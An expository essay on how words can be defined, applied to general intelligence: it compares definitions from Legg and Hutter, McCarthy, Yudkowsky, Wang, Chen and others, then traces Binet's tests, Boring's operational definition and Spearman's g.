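# Defining and measuring general intelligence, and the comparison with defining ethics

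## Ways to define a word: by description, by example and by procedure

Intelligence is the everyday word for whatever makes some minds better than others at learning, reasoning and solving problems. General intelligence is the kind that shows across many sorts of task. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. Engineers have set out to build it in machines and call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Neither group has an agreed definition. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, cites a survey by Monett and Lewis that found hundreds of definitions.

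People often agree about what is intelligent without having a definition of intelligence. Almost everybody would call a crow more intelligent than an earthworm, and most people, as Wang notes, would not call a program that sorts a list intelligent. They make these judgments immediately, but give different answers when asked for the rule behind them. Ethics seems similar, since two people can agree that a betrayal was wrong and never agree on what made it wrong. This similarity leads to the claim that general intelligence is as hard to define as ethics. Whether the claim holds depends partly on what a definition has to do, and there is more than one way to define a word.

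### Describing and pointing

An intensional definition states the properties a thing must have for the word to apply. Most dictionary definitions are of this kind. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Extensions and Intensions* (2008), someone asks what red is and is told that it is a colour. He asks what a colour is, is told that it is a property of a thing, and then has to ask what a property is. Yudkowsky, borrowing a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, likens this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A reader who understands none of the words to begin with finds each one explained only by other words he doesn't understand.

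The alternative is to point to examples. To define "red", Yudkowsky would point to a stop sign, somebody's red shirt, a traffic light, blood from a cut and a business card, and a strict teacher would have him also point to the sky and say "No". He calls this an extensional definition, and Swartz (1997) also lists pointing under "Defining by Extension". Strictly, though, an extensional definition has to cover everything the word applies to, which takes eight names for "planet of the solar system" but is impossible for "red". Pointing to a few examples and leaving the listener to generalise is ostensive definition, as a reader noted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay.

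Defining a word by example leaves much for the listener to work out. Suppose a room holds twenty objects and a teacher labels five of them "red" or "not red". Each of the other fifteen could be either, so 2^15, or 32,768, ways of sorting the objects are consistent with the labels. Five more labels reduce this to 1,024. Learners cope because they do not treat all these sortings as equally likely. Their eyes and habits are much like the teacher's, and they try the natural rules first.

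That mostly works. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled a Korean woman who had spoken English for some time, correctly called stop signs and blood red, and was astonished to learn that pennies are not. The commenter said that Korean uses one name for both red and the colour of pennies. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how this sort of failure happens. Her rule for "red" matched the English one on stop signs and blood but not on pennies, which nobody had thought to check.

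Examples and descriptions can both be misunderstood. If Yudkowsky points to one tiger and says "tiger", the listener may think the word means a dangerous animal, a male tiger or a yellow thing. If he describes a dangerous animal with yellow and black stripes, the listener may picture a giant hornet, because the description is true of tigers but too short to exclude hornets. He advises doing both together, so that the pointing rules out hornets and the description rules out other yellow things.

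The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" is an extensionally adequate description of George Washington, but not an intensionally adequate one, because another man could have held the office first. The weaker standard is often enough for "tiger", but it is risky for "intelligence", because a description that fits every mind so far may fail on a new kind of mind, which is the case people want help with.

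### The concept behind the definition

Describing and pointing are both ways to convey a concept to another person, and the concept is distinct from the definition used to convey it. Yudkowsky describes his concept of a tiger as a test his brain runs, in which a pattern of neurons takes a signal from the eyes and determines whether he is seeing a tiger. The test is the concept's intension, and whatever passes it is the extension. *Intension vs. extension*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of the test "does 2 evenly divide x?", which picks out 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Those few words state the whole test, but nobody could do the same for the test inside a program that has learned to recognise photographs of cats.

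The mental test a person uses to recognize a tiger is too complex to state in a sentence, and it runs without conscious attention. Yudkowsky says that definitions outside mathematics are usually treasure maps rather than treasure. This would partly explain why people agree about what is intelligent, since similar tests run in similar heads, but can't state the rule, since they never had it in words. Their agreement doesn't imply that a short rule exists.

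It also means that nobody can choose both a description and the things it describes. Yudkowsky uses Mars as an example. If we define Mars as a huge red rocky sphere with about a tenth of Earth's mass and 1.5 times its distance from the Sun, astronomers have to find out whether anything fits. If we instead point to a red light in the night sky and say "That's Mars", every description of it is a claim that may be false, including the claim that Mars is the god of war. Psychologists face the same choice. They can start from a description of intelligence and find out who satisfies it, though they may not like the answer, or they can start from people whom everybody calls clever and find out what those people have in common, if anything.

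Yudkowsky takes the extension of his tiger concept to be everything he calls a tiger, but some philosophers would object. Saul Kripke imagined a discovery that the animals we call tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion had fooled everyone. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes his view that "tiger" would still refer to those animals, even though the description in speakers' minds was false of them. If Kripke is right, the mental test can give the wrong answer about what the word applies to. It is unclear whether "intelligence" also refers to something in nature that people's judgments track imperfectly, or whether there are only the judgments.

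### Procedures

A definition can also consist of instructions. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, observed that a chemistry textbook may define lithium as the element whose atomic weight is very nearly 7. Peirce thought an author with a "more logical mind" would tell the reader how to get some. The reader would look among minerals that are glassy, translucent, grey or white, very hard, brittle and insoluble for one that gives a flame a crimson tinge. They would grind it with lime or witherite, fuse it, and dissolve what they could in muriatic acid. They would then evaporate the solution, extract the residue with sulphuric acid, purify it and convert it into a chloride. Melting the chloride and running a current through it from half a dozen powerful cells would produce a specimen of lithium, a globule of pinkish silvery metal that floats on gasoline.

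A reader can use Peirce's definition without a theory of atoms, and can act on it instead of only looking up more words. An operational definition generalises this idea by naming a procedure whose result determines whether, or how far, a word applies.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, took this much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his interest partly to his laboratory, where he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him and found that every known gauge broke down. He had to devise new gauges and ask what "pressure" meant at levels nobody could measure. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

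Bridgman's main example was length. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing light there and back. Neither method works for a distant star, since nobody can wait for the light to return, so astronomers rely on a long chain of inference. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly different concepts and should have different names. He would accept a single name if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be carried out, but only as a practical convenience.

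One of Bridgman's own cases helps show why this matters. A driver measures her speed using milestones and the clock on her dashboard, while an observer measures it using stationary clocks beside the road. At ordinary speeds, their results are indistinguishable. But in special relativity a moving clock runs slow, so if the observer's figure is v, the driver's is v/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. When the observer gets half the speed of light, the driver gets 0.58c. When he gets 99 per cent of it, she gets about 7c, and as his figure approaches the speed of light, hers grows without limit. Neither procedure is faulty. They agreed over the whole range in which anyone had tried them, but that agreement couldn't show which result should be called "speed" outside that range.

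The philosopher Carl Hempel thought Bridgman's remedy intolerable. If every procedure brings its own concept, there will be as many temperatures as there are ways to take one, and scientists must give up the simple, unified account they were looking for. Readings from a mercury thermometer and an electrical one could never conflict, because they would measure two different things. Donald Gillies objected that if the procedure is the whole meaning of the concept, then the procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures what it should. That would be a serious loss in psychology, where Edwin Boring, the Harvard psychologist who seems to have coined the word "operationism", had defined intelligence as what the tests test. On a strict reading of his definition, no intelligence test could be a bad one.

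Bridgman later conceded that his formula, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far". Psychology kept a looser version. In the 1950s researchers began using several procedures for one concept and checking whether the results converged. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scientist who offers an operational definition gives a partial and provisional account of how she uses a term, by saying which signs she will accept as evidence of the thing. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a way to measure it in his experiments. Under the looser view, a colleague could still object that six hours without food may affect a small rat more than a large one. Psychologists would call this a question of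 construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute its makers say it measures.

### Replacing the concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1950 that when an everyday concept is too vague for any exact definition to match, as he found with "probability", we should replace it with a better one. He called this explication. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the work into two steps. The philosopher first explains in ordinary words which use of the old concept is at issue, for example by listing cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. She then introduces a new concept, governed by explicit rules, that can replace the old one in a theory.

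The first step, specifying which meaning is intended, can resolve much of the confusion by itself. Carnap found that people who argued about probability had two notions in mind: how strongly the evidence confirms a claim, and how often a kind of event happens in the long run. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), Carnap held that no broader concept covers both. Anyone who did not specify which of the two he meant was likely to run into trouble, however careful his definition.

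Carnap's standard example of the process is "fish". According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, the Oxford English Dictionary records a popular sense of the word that covers any animal living exclusively in the water, and starfish and crayfish still carry the name. Brun observes that the everyday concept suits fishmongers perfectly well. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap labelled *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales even though they had counted as fish. Someone who sides with Kripke might say that sailors had been wrong about whales all along. On Carnap's account, the zoologists changed concepts because the new one served biology better.

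Carnap gave four criteria for such an exchange, each a matter of degree:

- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one, though Carnap permitted "considerable differences".
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: scientists can state many general laws with it.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are as simple as the other three criteria allow.

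*Piscis* is less similar to the older concept of fish, because it excludes whales, but it is more exact and fruitful. Chen illustrates why similarity matters with the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition, which includes the ability "to understand and learn well", is close to what people mean but inexact, because "understand" is about as vague as "intelligence".

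Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the definition of "planet" as an example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet and the other eight kept theirs. No observation of Pluto could refute this definition, so a critic has to argue that a different one would serve astronomers better. Once the definition is adopted, however, it is a fact that Pluto does not meet it. Unlike an explication, a lexicographer's report of how people use a word can be wrong.

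Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so stating a problem precisely may make it disappear. That sometimes happens, but a person who asks whether an octopus is intelligent, and is given its score on a newly defined scale, can fairly say that this doesn't answer the question. Carnap's defender then has to show, rather than assume, that the original question was confused.

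The four criteria can also conflict. Wang, who applies them to intelligence, compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. He defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen applies the same criteria and defines it as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Neither is necessarily mistaken, since Wang wanted a definition that would give the builders of intelligent machines a clear goal, and Chen wanted one for comparing machines with people.

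## Definitions of intelligence in words and the cases that test them

The psychologist Alfred Binet defined intelligence in 1905, and people have proposed definitions ever since. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), lists 71 of them. Eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups, including a statement that 52 experts signed. Another 35 come from psychologists, and the other 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence.

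Some of the psychologists barely seem to be describing the same thing. Binet put judgement, or good sense, at the centre of intelligence. L. L. Thurstone chose the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction and think again. Cyril Burt wanted to exclude the effects of a child's zeal and industry, whereas Stoddard's definition included the ability to keep working at tasks that demand concentrated effort. J. Drever thought intelligence could not be defined, but offered the two definitions he found least objectionable.

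Legg and Hutter still found strong similarities. In most of the definitions, intelligence is a property of an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They combined these features by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because they thought an agent would need both to succeed in many environments.

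Legg and Hutter's definition is closer to those of AI researchers than to those from dictionaries and groups. Half of the AI researchers' definitions use the word "goal", and none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups does. Twelve of those 18 mention learning, compared with only two of the AI researchers' definitions. Legg and Hutter kept "goal" and treated learning as a consequence of achieving goals. They would be wrong about this if something could achieve goals everywhere without learning anything.

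### The rivals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical abilities such as strength. Chen imagines an ordinary person sitting inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. She can solve many problems with the robot that she can't solve alone, but nobody would say that climbing into it made her more intelligent. She is also no more intelligent under McCarthy's definition, because the robot's motors account for the extra success. A person with a calculator is a harder case, because the calculator's contribution is also computational.

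Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means across many kinds of task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found, adopted this as a working definition. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* compares two agents that are equally good at making the world match their preferences, one of which uses far more resources. The agent that uses fewer seems more intelligent, so MIRI proposes dividing what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses.

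Legg and Hutter rejected this idea. In a passage that Wang quotes, they called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it takes. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit. He is right about time, but few people would consider someone less intelligent because their brain used more energy.

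Wang's own definition goes further by requiring an intelligent system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient if the system already has a perfect procedure for the problem, and resources are sufficient if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. Wang's system has limited speed and memory, and must respond in time to new tasks that can arrive at any moment and be on any subject. By adaptation he means a system's attempt, within its own lifetime, to use past experience to deal with what comes next. The attempt counts even if it fails because the future turned out differently. Chen reports that when Monett and Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions, Wang's got the most support, with 56 per cent agreeing or strongly agreeing.

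Other researchers equate intelligence with prediction. Chen traces their view to a theory that the brain's most important job is to predict what is going on around it and to correct its predictions when they are wrong. His example is a student who allows 30 minutes to walk to school, finds herself only halfway there after 20, revises her prediction and starts running. Chen's own definition also requires an intelligent being to benefit from its predictions.

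These definitions differ on three cases: a book that lists the right response to every situation, a thermostat, and a bundle of specialised programs. The table shows how each definition, read literally, classifies them, with the deciding word in quotation marks.

| Definition | Response book | Thermostat | Bundle of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | In, with the top score | In, near the bottom ("wide range") | In, and higher with each program added |
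| The computational part of achieving goals | In, if looking up an answer counts as "computational" | In, barely | In |
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Out ("efficient") | Out, if "cross-domain" is an entry requirement | Disputed ("cross-domain") |
| Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Out ("adapt") | Out ("adapt") | Out ("insufficient") |
| Predicting | In | Out | In, where its programs predict |
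| Predicting and benefiting | Out ("benefit") | Out ("predict") | Out ("benefit") |

### A book of right answers

Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, asks readers to imagine an enormous book that tells them how to accomplish any goal. One page is for someone whose girlfriend has just left him on a rainy Wednesday afternoon, and tells him to get ice cream, cry a bit and go back to studying maths. Other pages hold proofs of famous conjectures and the best possible forecast of next week's weather. Vastola thinks the book is obviously intelligent. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block had come to the opposite conclusion about a similar device, an imagined machine that stored every sensible conversation of a certain length and replied by looking up the next line. Block thought that any intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

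If we add a robot that finds the page and does what is written there, the book achieves as many goals as anything could in every environment. By Legg and Hutter's definition, nothing could be more intelligent. But the book has never learned anything, so success in many environments doesn't imply learning after all.

They could correctly reply that no such book can exist. Even a book of replies to messages of exactly 100 characters, written only in lower-case letters and spaces, would need 27^100 entries, or about 10^143, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. So the definition may have a possible counterexample here but no actual one, which is good enough for comparing agents that exist. But success then implies learning only for agents with limited resources, and Legg and Hutter refused to put such limits in the definition.

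Vastola explains how limits lead to learning. A child who can't memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers can learn to add the units, carry if necessary and add the tens. This rule takes much less memory than the list, but more time to use. Being able to revise rules also helps, because nobody knows in advance which ones will work. Vastola therefore defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals "under constraints". He adds the last two words to a definition by the physicist Max Tegmark because they make rulebooks less interesting, and people and neural networks more interesting. He still calls the book intelligent, which fits poorly with a definition that mentions constraints the book doesn't meet.

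The word "efficient" in Yudkowsky's definition also excludes the book. The book achieves everything, but storing it would take more space than the universe has, so its achievement divided by the resources it uses is almost zero. This works only if storage counts as a resource. If only time counted, a well-indexed book would score as highly intelligent.

Under McCarthy's one-line definition, the book seems to qualify as intelligent, since looking something up is a computation, though a trivial one. His fuller account points toward excluding the book, because it draws no inferences. In *Defining intelligence* (JMC, 1983), a note filed under his initials, he wrote that an intelligent entity is good at understanding its situation, and that understanding involves drawing appropriate inferences. He thought successful action may demonstrate understanding but is not the same thing.

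Wang's definition excludes the book regardless of its size. The book already has an answer to every problem, so its knowledge is never insufficient, and it never changes. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", however great. This puts a perfect book in the same class as an animal's instincts. Wang accepts that instinct can be simpler and more efficient than intelligence when the environment hardly changes.

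### A thermostat

James Albus, whose definition of intelligence is in Legg and Hutter's list, asked for a definition with a range from an insect to an Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build (quoted by MIRI). His scale therefore includes a device that compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on or off.

Legg and Hutter's definition has that range if a thermostat has a goal. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, defines a goal as something desired, which seems to rule thermostats out, but he allows goals to be implicit and says all natural beings have at least implicit goals. If a bacterium has an implicit goal of reaching food, it is hard to say why a thermostat doesn't have one of keeping the room at 20 degrees. If it does, Legg and Hutter's "wide range" criterion puts it near the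 bottom, because it pursues one goal in one kind of place.

Yudkowsky's definition, if taken as plain division of goals achieved by resources used, can rank a thermostat above a person because a thermostat uses so little power. Suppose that, of a thousand varied goals, a thermostat can achieve one on a hundredth of a watt, and a person can achieve 900 on the roughly 20 watts that a human brain uses. The thermostat achieves 100 goals per watt and the person 45, so the definition makes the thermostat more than twice as intelligent. "Cross-domain" therefore has to be an entry requirement that excludes anything with a single skill before the division. MIRI also mentions a version that subtracts a penalty for resources, which avoids the problem if the penalty is small enough.

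Wang excludes the thermostat because its ability never changes. But some thermostats learn when a household gets up and goes to bed, so they adapt within their own lifetimes and on limited information. They lack openness, because nobody can give them a new kind of task. An ordinary thermostat also fails both definitions based on prediction, because it reacts to the present temperature and forecasts nothing.

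People disagree about whether a very low score is a harmless result. Vastola thinks it is, and counts even single cells as intelligent to some extent. Wang objects that if traditional computers already have a little intelligence, researchers learn nothing new from the word about what to build.

### A bundle of narrow programs

In the third case, from MIRI's *What is AGI?*, Luke Muehlhauser imagines a team combining the best specialised programs into one system. This "Kludge AI" would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. He points out that most people are also terrible or mediocre at most things and far above average at only a few. Extra hardware would also raise the system's performance in many areas at once, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

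Muehlhauser still denies that the Kludge AI has general intelligence, because it might be unable to solve more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary surroundings, or to use what it learned in one area in another. This reason goes beyond the definition he was using, "efficient cross-domain optimization", which doesn't mention transferring learning between domains. The Kludge AI is a bundle of programs that does operate in several domains. The word "efficient" might count against it, since programs that share nothing waste memory, but that would only lower its score.

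If we judge only by results, each program the team adds makes the system more intelligent but never turns it into a different kind of system. With a separate program for every situation, it would be equivalent to the response book. So anyone who calls the Kludge AI intelligent because of the range of things it can do must also call the book intelligent, or explain where to draw the line between them.

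The Kludge AI would fail Wang's definition at the first task its team didn't foresee. A system that meets the definition tries to work out what to do from whatever it knows, perhaps badly, while the Kludge AI has no program to run. The team could add a program that learns new tasks, but then that program would make the system general and the others would only save it time. The hopes that I.J. Good and other early researchers had for chess show why this distinction matters. MIRI quotes Good's 1976 claim that a grandmaster-level program would bring engineers "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. Machines later beat the best human players without being able to do much else.

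### Chen's grades

Chen compared six definitions using Carnap's four criteria, with the aim of finding one that applies equally to people and machines. He ruled out any definition with a serious deficiency on any of the four. He wrote his grades as prose, without scores, and in brief they are these:

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Weak: leaves out animals and infants | Good | High for people, doubtful for machines | Weak: many subtests and weights |
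| Solving complex problems | Flawed: can favour specialists | Weakest point: "complex" is vague | Doubtful: the hardest problems have no known answers | Excellent |
| Maximising reward | Weak: can favour greed over patience | Mixed: "reward" differs between people and machines | High within AI, poor for comparing people with machines | Excellent |
| Adapting to environments | Weak: includes bacteria | Potentially high | Limited: nobody can test every environment | Very good |
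| Learning efficiently | Weakest point: children would outrank adults | Doubtful: learning curves cross | Satisfactory | Weak: assumes unlimited data and computing |
| Predicting | Weak: includes weather forecasting | Some doubts | High | Excellent |

Many of these grades depend on Chen's own judgement. He assesses the simplicity of two definitions with only a sentence of praise each. He marks IQ tests down because their subtests and weights are complicated, but gives full marks to defining intelligence as solving complex problems. Anyone who tried to measure that would also need a set of problems and weights. He also treats the inclusion of bacteria as a serious fault, while Vastola sees no fault in it. Fruitfulness is even harder to grade, and Chen concedes that only future research can show whether a definition is fruitful.

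Chen's objection to defining intelligence as learning efficiency, a definition he takes from the AI researcher François Chollet, has a worse problem. He argues that machines already learn some tasks so much faster than people that they would be far more intelligent than us under this definition, which contradicts the prevailing view. But he wanted a definition in order to find out how machines compare with people, so he can't reject one just because it contradicts that view.

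Prediction comes closest to satisfying Chen, except in the case of weather forecasts. If two people foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella, a definition based on prediction alone rates them equally. Chen therefore adds "gainability", the capacity to gain something from a prediction, which consists of thinking of available actions and judging how good their results would be. He gives the example of two people who foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply, rents them out when demand is high and makes a fortune. Their forecasts are equally good, but Chen says the second person is more intelligent.

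He also distinguishes quick predictions, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit you, from slower ones that people make without a prompt and revise as they learn more. He thinks AI makes the first kind but not the second, and concludes that no AI agent in wide commercial use counts as intelligent. He tested none of them, so his conclusion depends on whether he describes correctly how they work.

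Chen suggests a test in which a person and a machine do the laundry in the same simulated world. The experimenters control the weather and the accuracy of the forecast. They measure prediction by asking each subject when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and then measure benefit by checking how wet the clothes are. This would be a fair comparison of how well the two do laundry, but the experimenters have decided in advance that dry clothes are the benefit that matters.

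### Which goals, and which environments

Most of these definitions broadly agree that intelligence means doing well in varied or unfamiliar situations. They disagree about the cases partly because Yudkowsky and Wang care how an agent gets its results, and Legg and Hutter do not. Even if everyone agreed on whether method matters, they would still have to decide which goals and environments count. Vastola says that general intelligence concerns some large set of goals, and that nobody seems to know how large it is or what belongs in it. He borrows a comparison from Tegmark, who imagined someone proposing an "athletic quotient" that would predict the winner of every Olympic event. A person who can lift 500 kilograms is probably too bulky to win a medal in gymnastics, so nobody can rank athletes in a single order without first deciding how much each sport counts.

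MIRI acknowledges this in a footnote. A more precise definition would need a standard list of preferences and environments, and MIRI suggests giving more weight to those that matter to us. Doing science would then count for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole. A painter might dispute the first weighting, though hardly anyone would dispute the second.

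The psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection disagree about who should choose which achievements count. Howard Gardner defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems or make products that at least one culture values. Robert Sternberg leaves the choice to each person, defining intelligence as skill in achieving whatever that person wants from life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. By his definition, someone who is good at achieving modest goals may be more intelligent than an ambitious physicist who fails.

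McCarthy deliberately left the question open. In the 1983 JMC note he put "goals" and "understanding" in quotation marks to show that they were undefined, and said that only the whole group of such terms would connect with behaviour. He compared this with physics, which has no operational definition of a charmed quark. Undefined terms may be acceptable in a theory of intelligence, but they don't help anyone compare a machine that can prove theorems but not make tea with one that can do the reverse. To say which is more intelligent, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts.

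## Intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure

Anyone who adds up the marks on a mental test has decided, intentionally or not, how much each ability counts. Psychologists began scoring such tests in 1905 because French schools needed a way to sort pupils. Most of the arguments about what the scores measure came later.

### Thirty tests for the schools of Paris

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed Alfred Binet to a commission on children who could not keep up in Paris schools. The commission wanted special classes for these children and needed a way to identify them. As Minton (1998) explains in an introduction to the paper that resulted, Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, tried various tests on children aged two to twelve, some normal and some whom adults already considered backward. Binet and Simon kept thirty tests that clearly separated the two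 groups. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes follow it. In the hardest, the child has to explain the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) complained that physicians listened to the parents and scarcely looked at the child. Parents who wanted their child to stay in an ordinary school said he understood everything, while those who wanted him to have free board and lodging in an institution might even teach him to act stupid. A series of short tests, lasting twenty minutes at most, let the examiner check what the parents said.

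Binet was looking, roughly, for judgement. He knew a girl whose memory was far better than his own, and still considered her a classic case of imbecility. But he didn't derive his tests from this idea. Children under two show too little judgement to test, so the scale starts with coordination and attention. He tried tests on children and kept the ones that worked. He compared psychologists who invented tests from theory alone to a man who colonises Algeria on a map, still in his dressing gown.

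Binet denied that his scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because one mind can't be laid on top of another the way two lengths can. The scale only ranked children, which was enough to decide who needed a special class.

In 1908 Binet and Simon sorted their tests by age, putting a test at the six-year level if at least 75 per cent of six-year-olds passed it. Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American children, calculated an intelligence quotient, or IQ, by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old therefore had an IQ of 133. According to the philosopher Gökhan Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Terman removed questions that were too hard or too easy so that the average child of each age would score 100.

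### Boring's definition

American army psychologists tested large numbers of recruits during the First World War, and their finding that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen alarmed the public. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) argued in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, published in *The New Republic*, that an intelligence test does not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length. People have learned to isolate length, he wrote, whether in soldiers or in a heap of bricks.

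The following year the same magazine published Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. "Intelligence is what the tests test," Boring wrote. He called this a narrow definition and a starting point, which psychologists should keep only until further observation allowed them to extend it. He wished they had chosen a technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. In Carnap's terms, he was offering a new concept and warning readers not to confuse it with the old one.

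Boring used his definition to limit what a low score could imply. Some competent army surgeons did badly on the tests, and he saw no contradiction, because their knowledge and skill were special abilities that the tests left out. Critics also complained that the tests rewarded speed over care. Boring replied that tested intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and that people with less of it have to climb the hill in low gear. This is a good reply to someone who treats a score as a judgment of the whole mind, but it doesn't answer the objection that the tests should have allowed more time, because under Boring's definition a different test might measure something else.

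If intelligence is literally whatever intelligence tests measure, no score can be mistaken, so Binet's coached child became less intelligent when his parents taught him to fail. Boring could reply that the examiner must give the test properly, but "properly" would have to mean "so that it reveals the child's real ability", and the definition was supposed to avoid the idea of real ability.

Boring didn't keep to the literal reading himself. Later in the article he treated intelligence as something underlying the scores, describing it as a "common factor" in many abilities and claiming that it develops mostly in childhood and is largely predetermined by the age of five.

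### How one factor summarises many scores

The idea of a common factor came from the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared children's results in different school subjects with their ability to tell apart two nearly identical musical notes. He described each comparison with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they show no such tendency, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. These are his figures for boys at a preparatory school, adjusted for age:

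| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation was positive, so a boy who was good at Latin was likely to be better than average at mathematics, and even at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many kinds of mental tests. Few of them dispute the pattern, but they disagree about what explains it.

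Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general ability, now called *g*, and on something specific to that test. If we express all scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, then

score = λ × *g* + specific part.

The number λ is the test's loading, which is also its correlation with *g*. The specific parts are unrelated, so two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

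Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Their loadings on *g* must then be equal, with λ × λ = 0.5, so each loading is about 0.71. Squaring the loading gives the share of a test's variance that comes from *g*, which here is half. The other half comes from abilities that only that test uses, and from luck. Boring said that a capacity with a 60 per cent correlation with intelligence was about 60 per cent intelligence, but he seems to have forgotten to square the correlation, which on Spearman's reckoning would give 36 per cent.

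Three tests are too few to check whether a single factor is enough to explain their correlations, because a suitable choice of three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations. With more tests, the model predicts that if classics has a somewhat higher loading than French, its correlations with the other subjects will all be higher by the same ratio. In Spearman's table, the correlation for classics divided by the one for French is 1.16 with English, 1.04 with mathematics, 1.02 with pitch and 1.11 with music. These ratios are close enough to explain why Spearman was impressed.

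His bolder results are less reliable. Measurement errors make correlations look smaller than they are, so he raised his figures to compensate. By one formula, the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination was 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in the other, although no true correlation can exceed 1. He averaged these with results from a second formula and concluded that the two were practically the same thing.

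In 1904 Spearman was cautious about what explained the correlations, and wrote of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He later thought of it as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

### The same correlations with no common cause

The words in Spearman's brackets matter. Suppose there are three independent abilities, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with a variance of 1, so that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at the others. The first test measures *a* + *b*, the second *b* + *c*, and the third *a* + *c*. Each test has a variance of 2, and any two tests share one ability with a variance of 1, so their correlation is 1/2.

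These correlations are the same as in the earlier example, where *g* accounted for half the variance of each test. A psychologist who saw only the scores would calculate the same loadings of 0.71. But no ability contributes to all three tests here, so *g* does not correspond to any ability.

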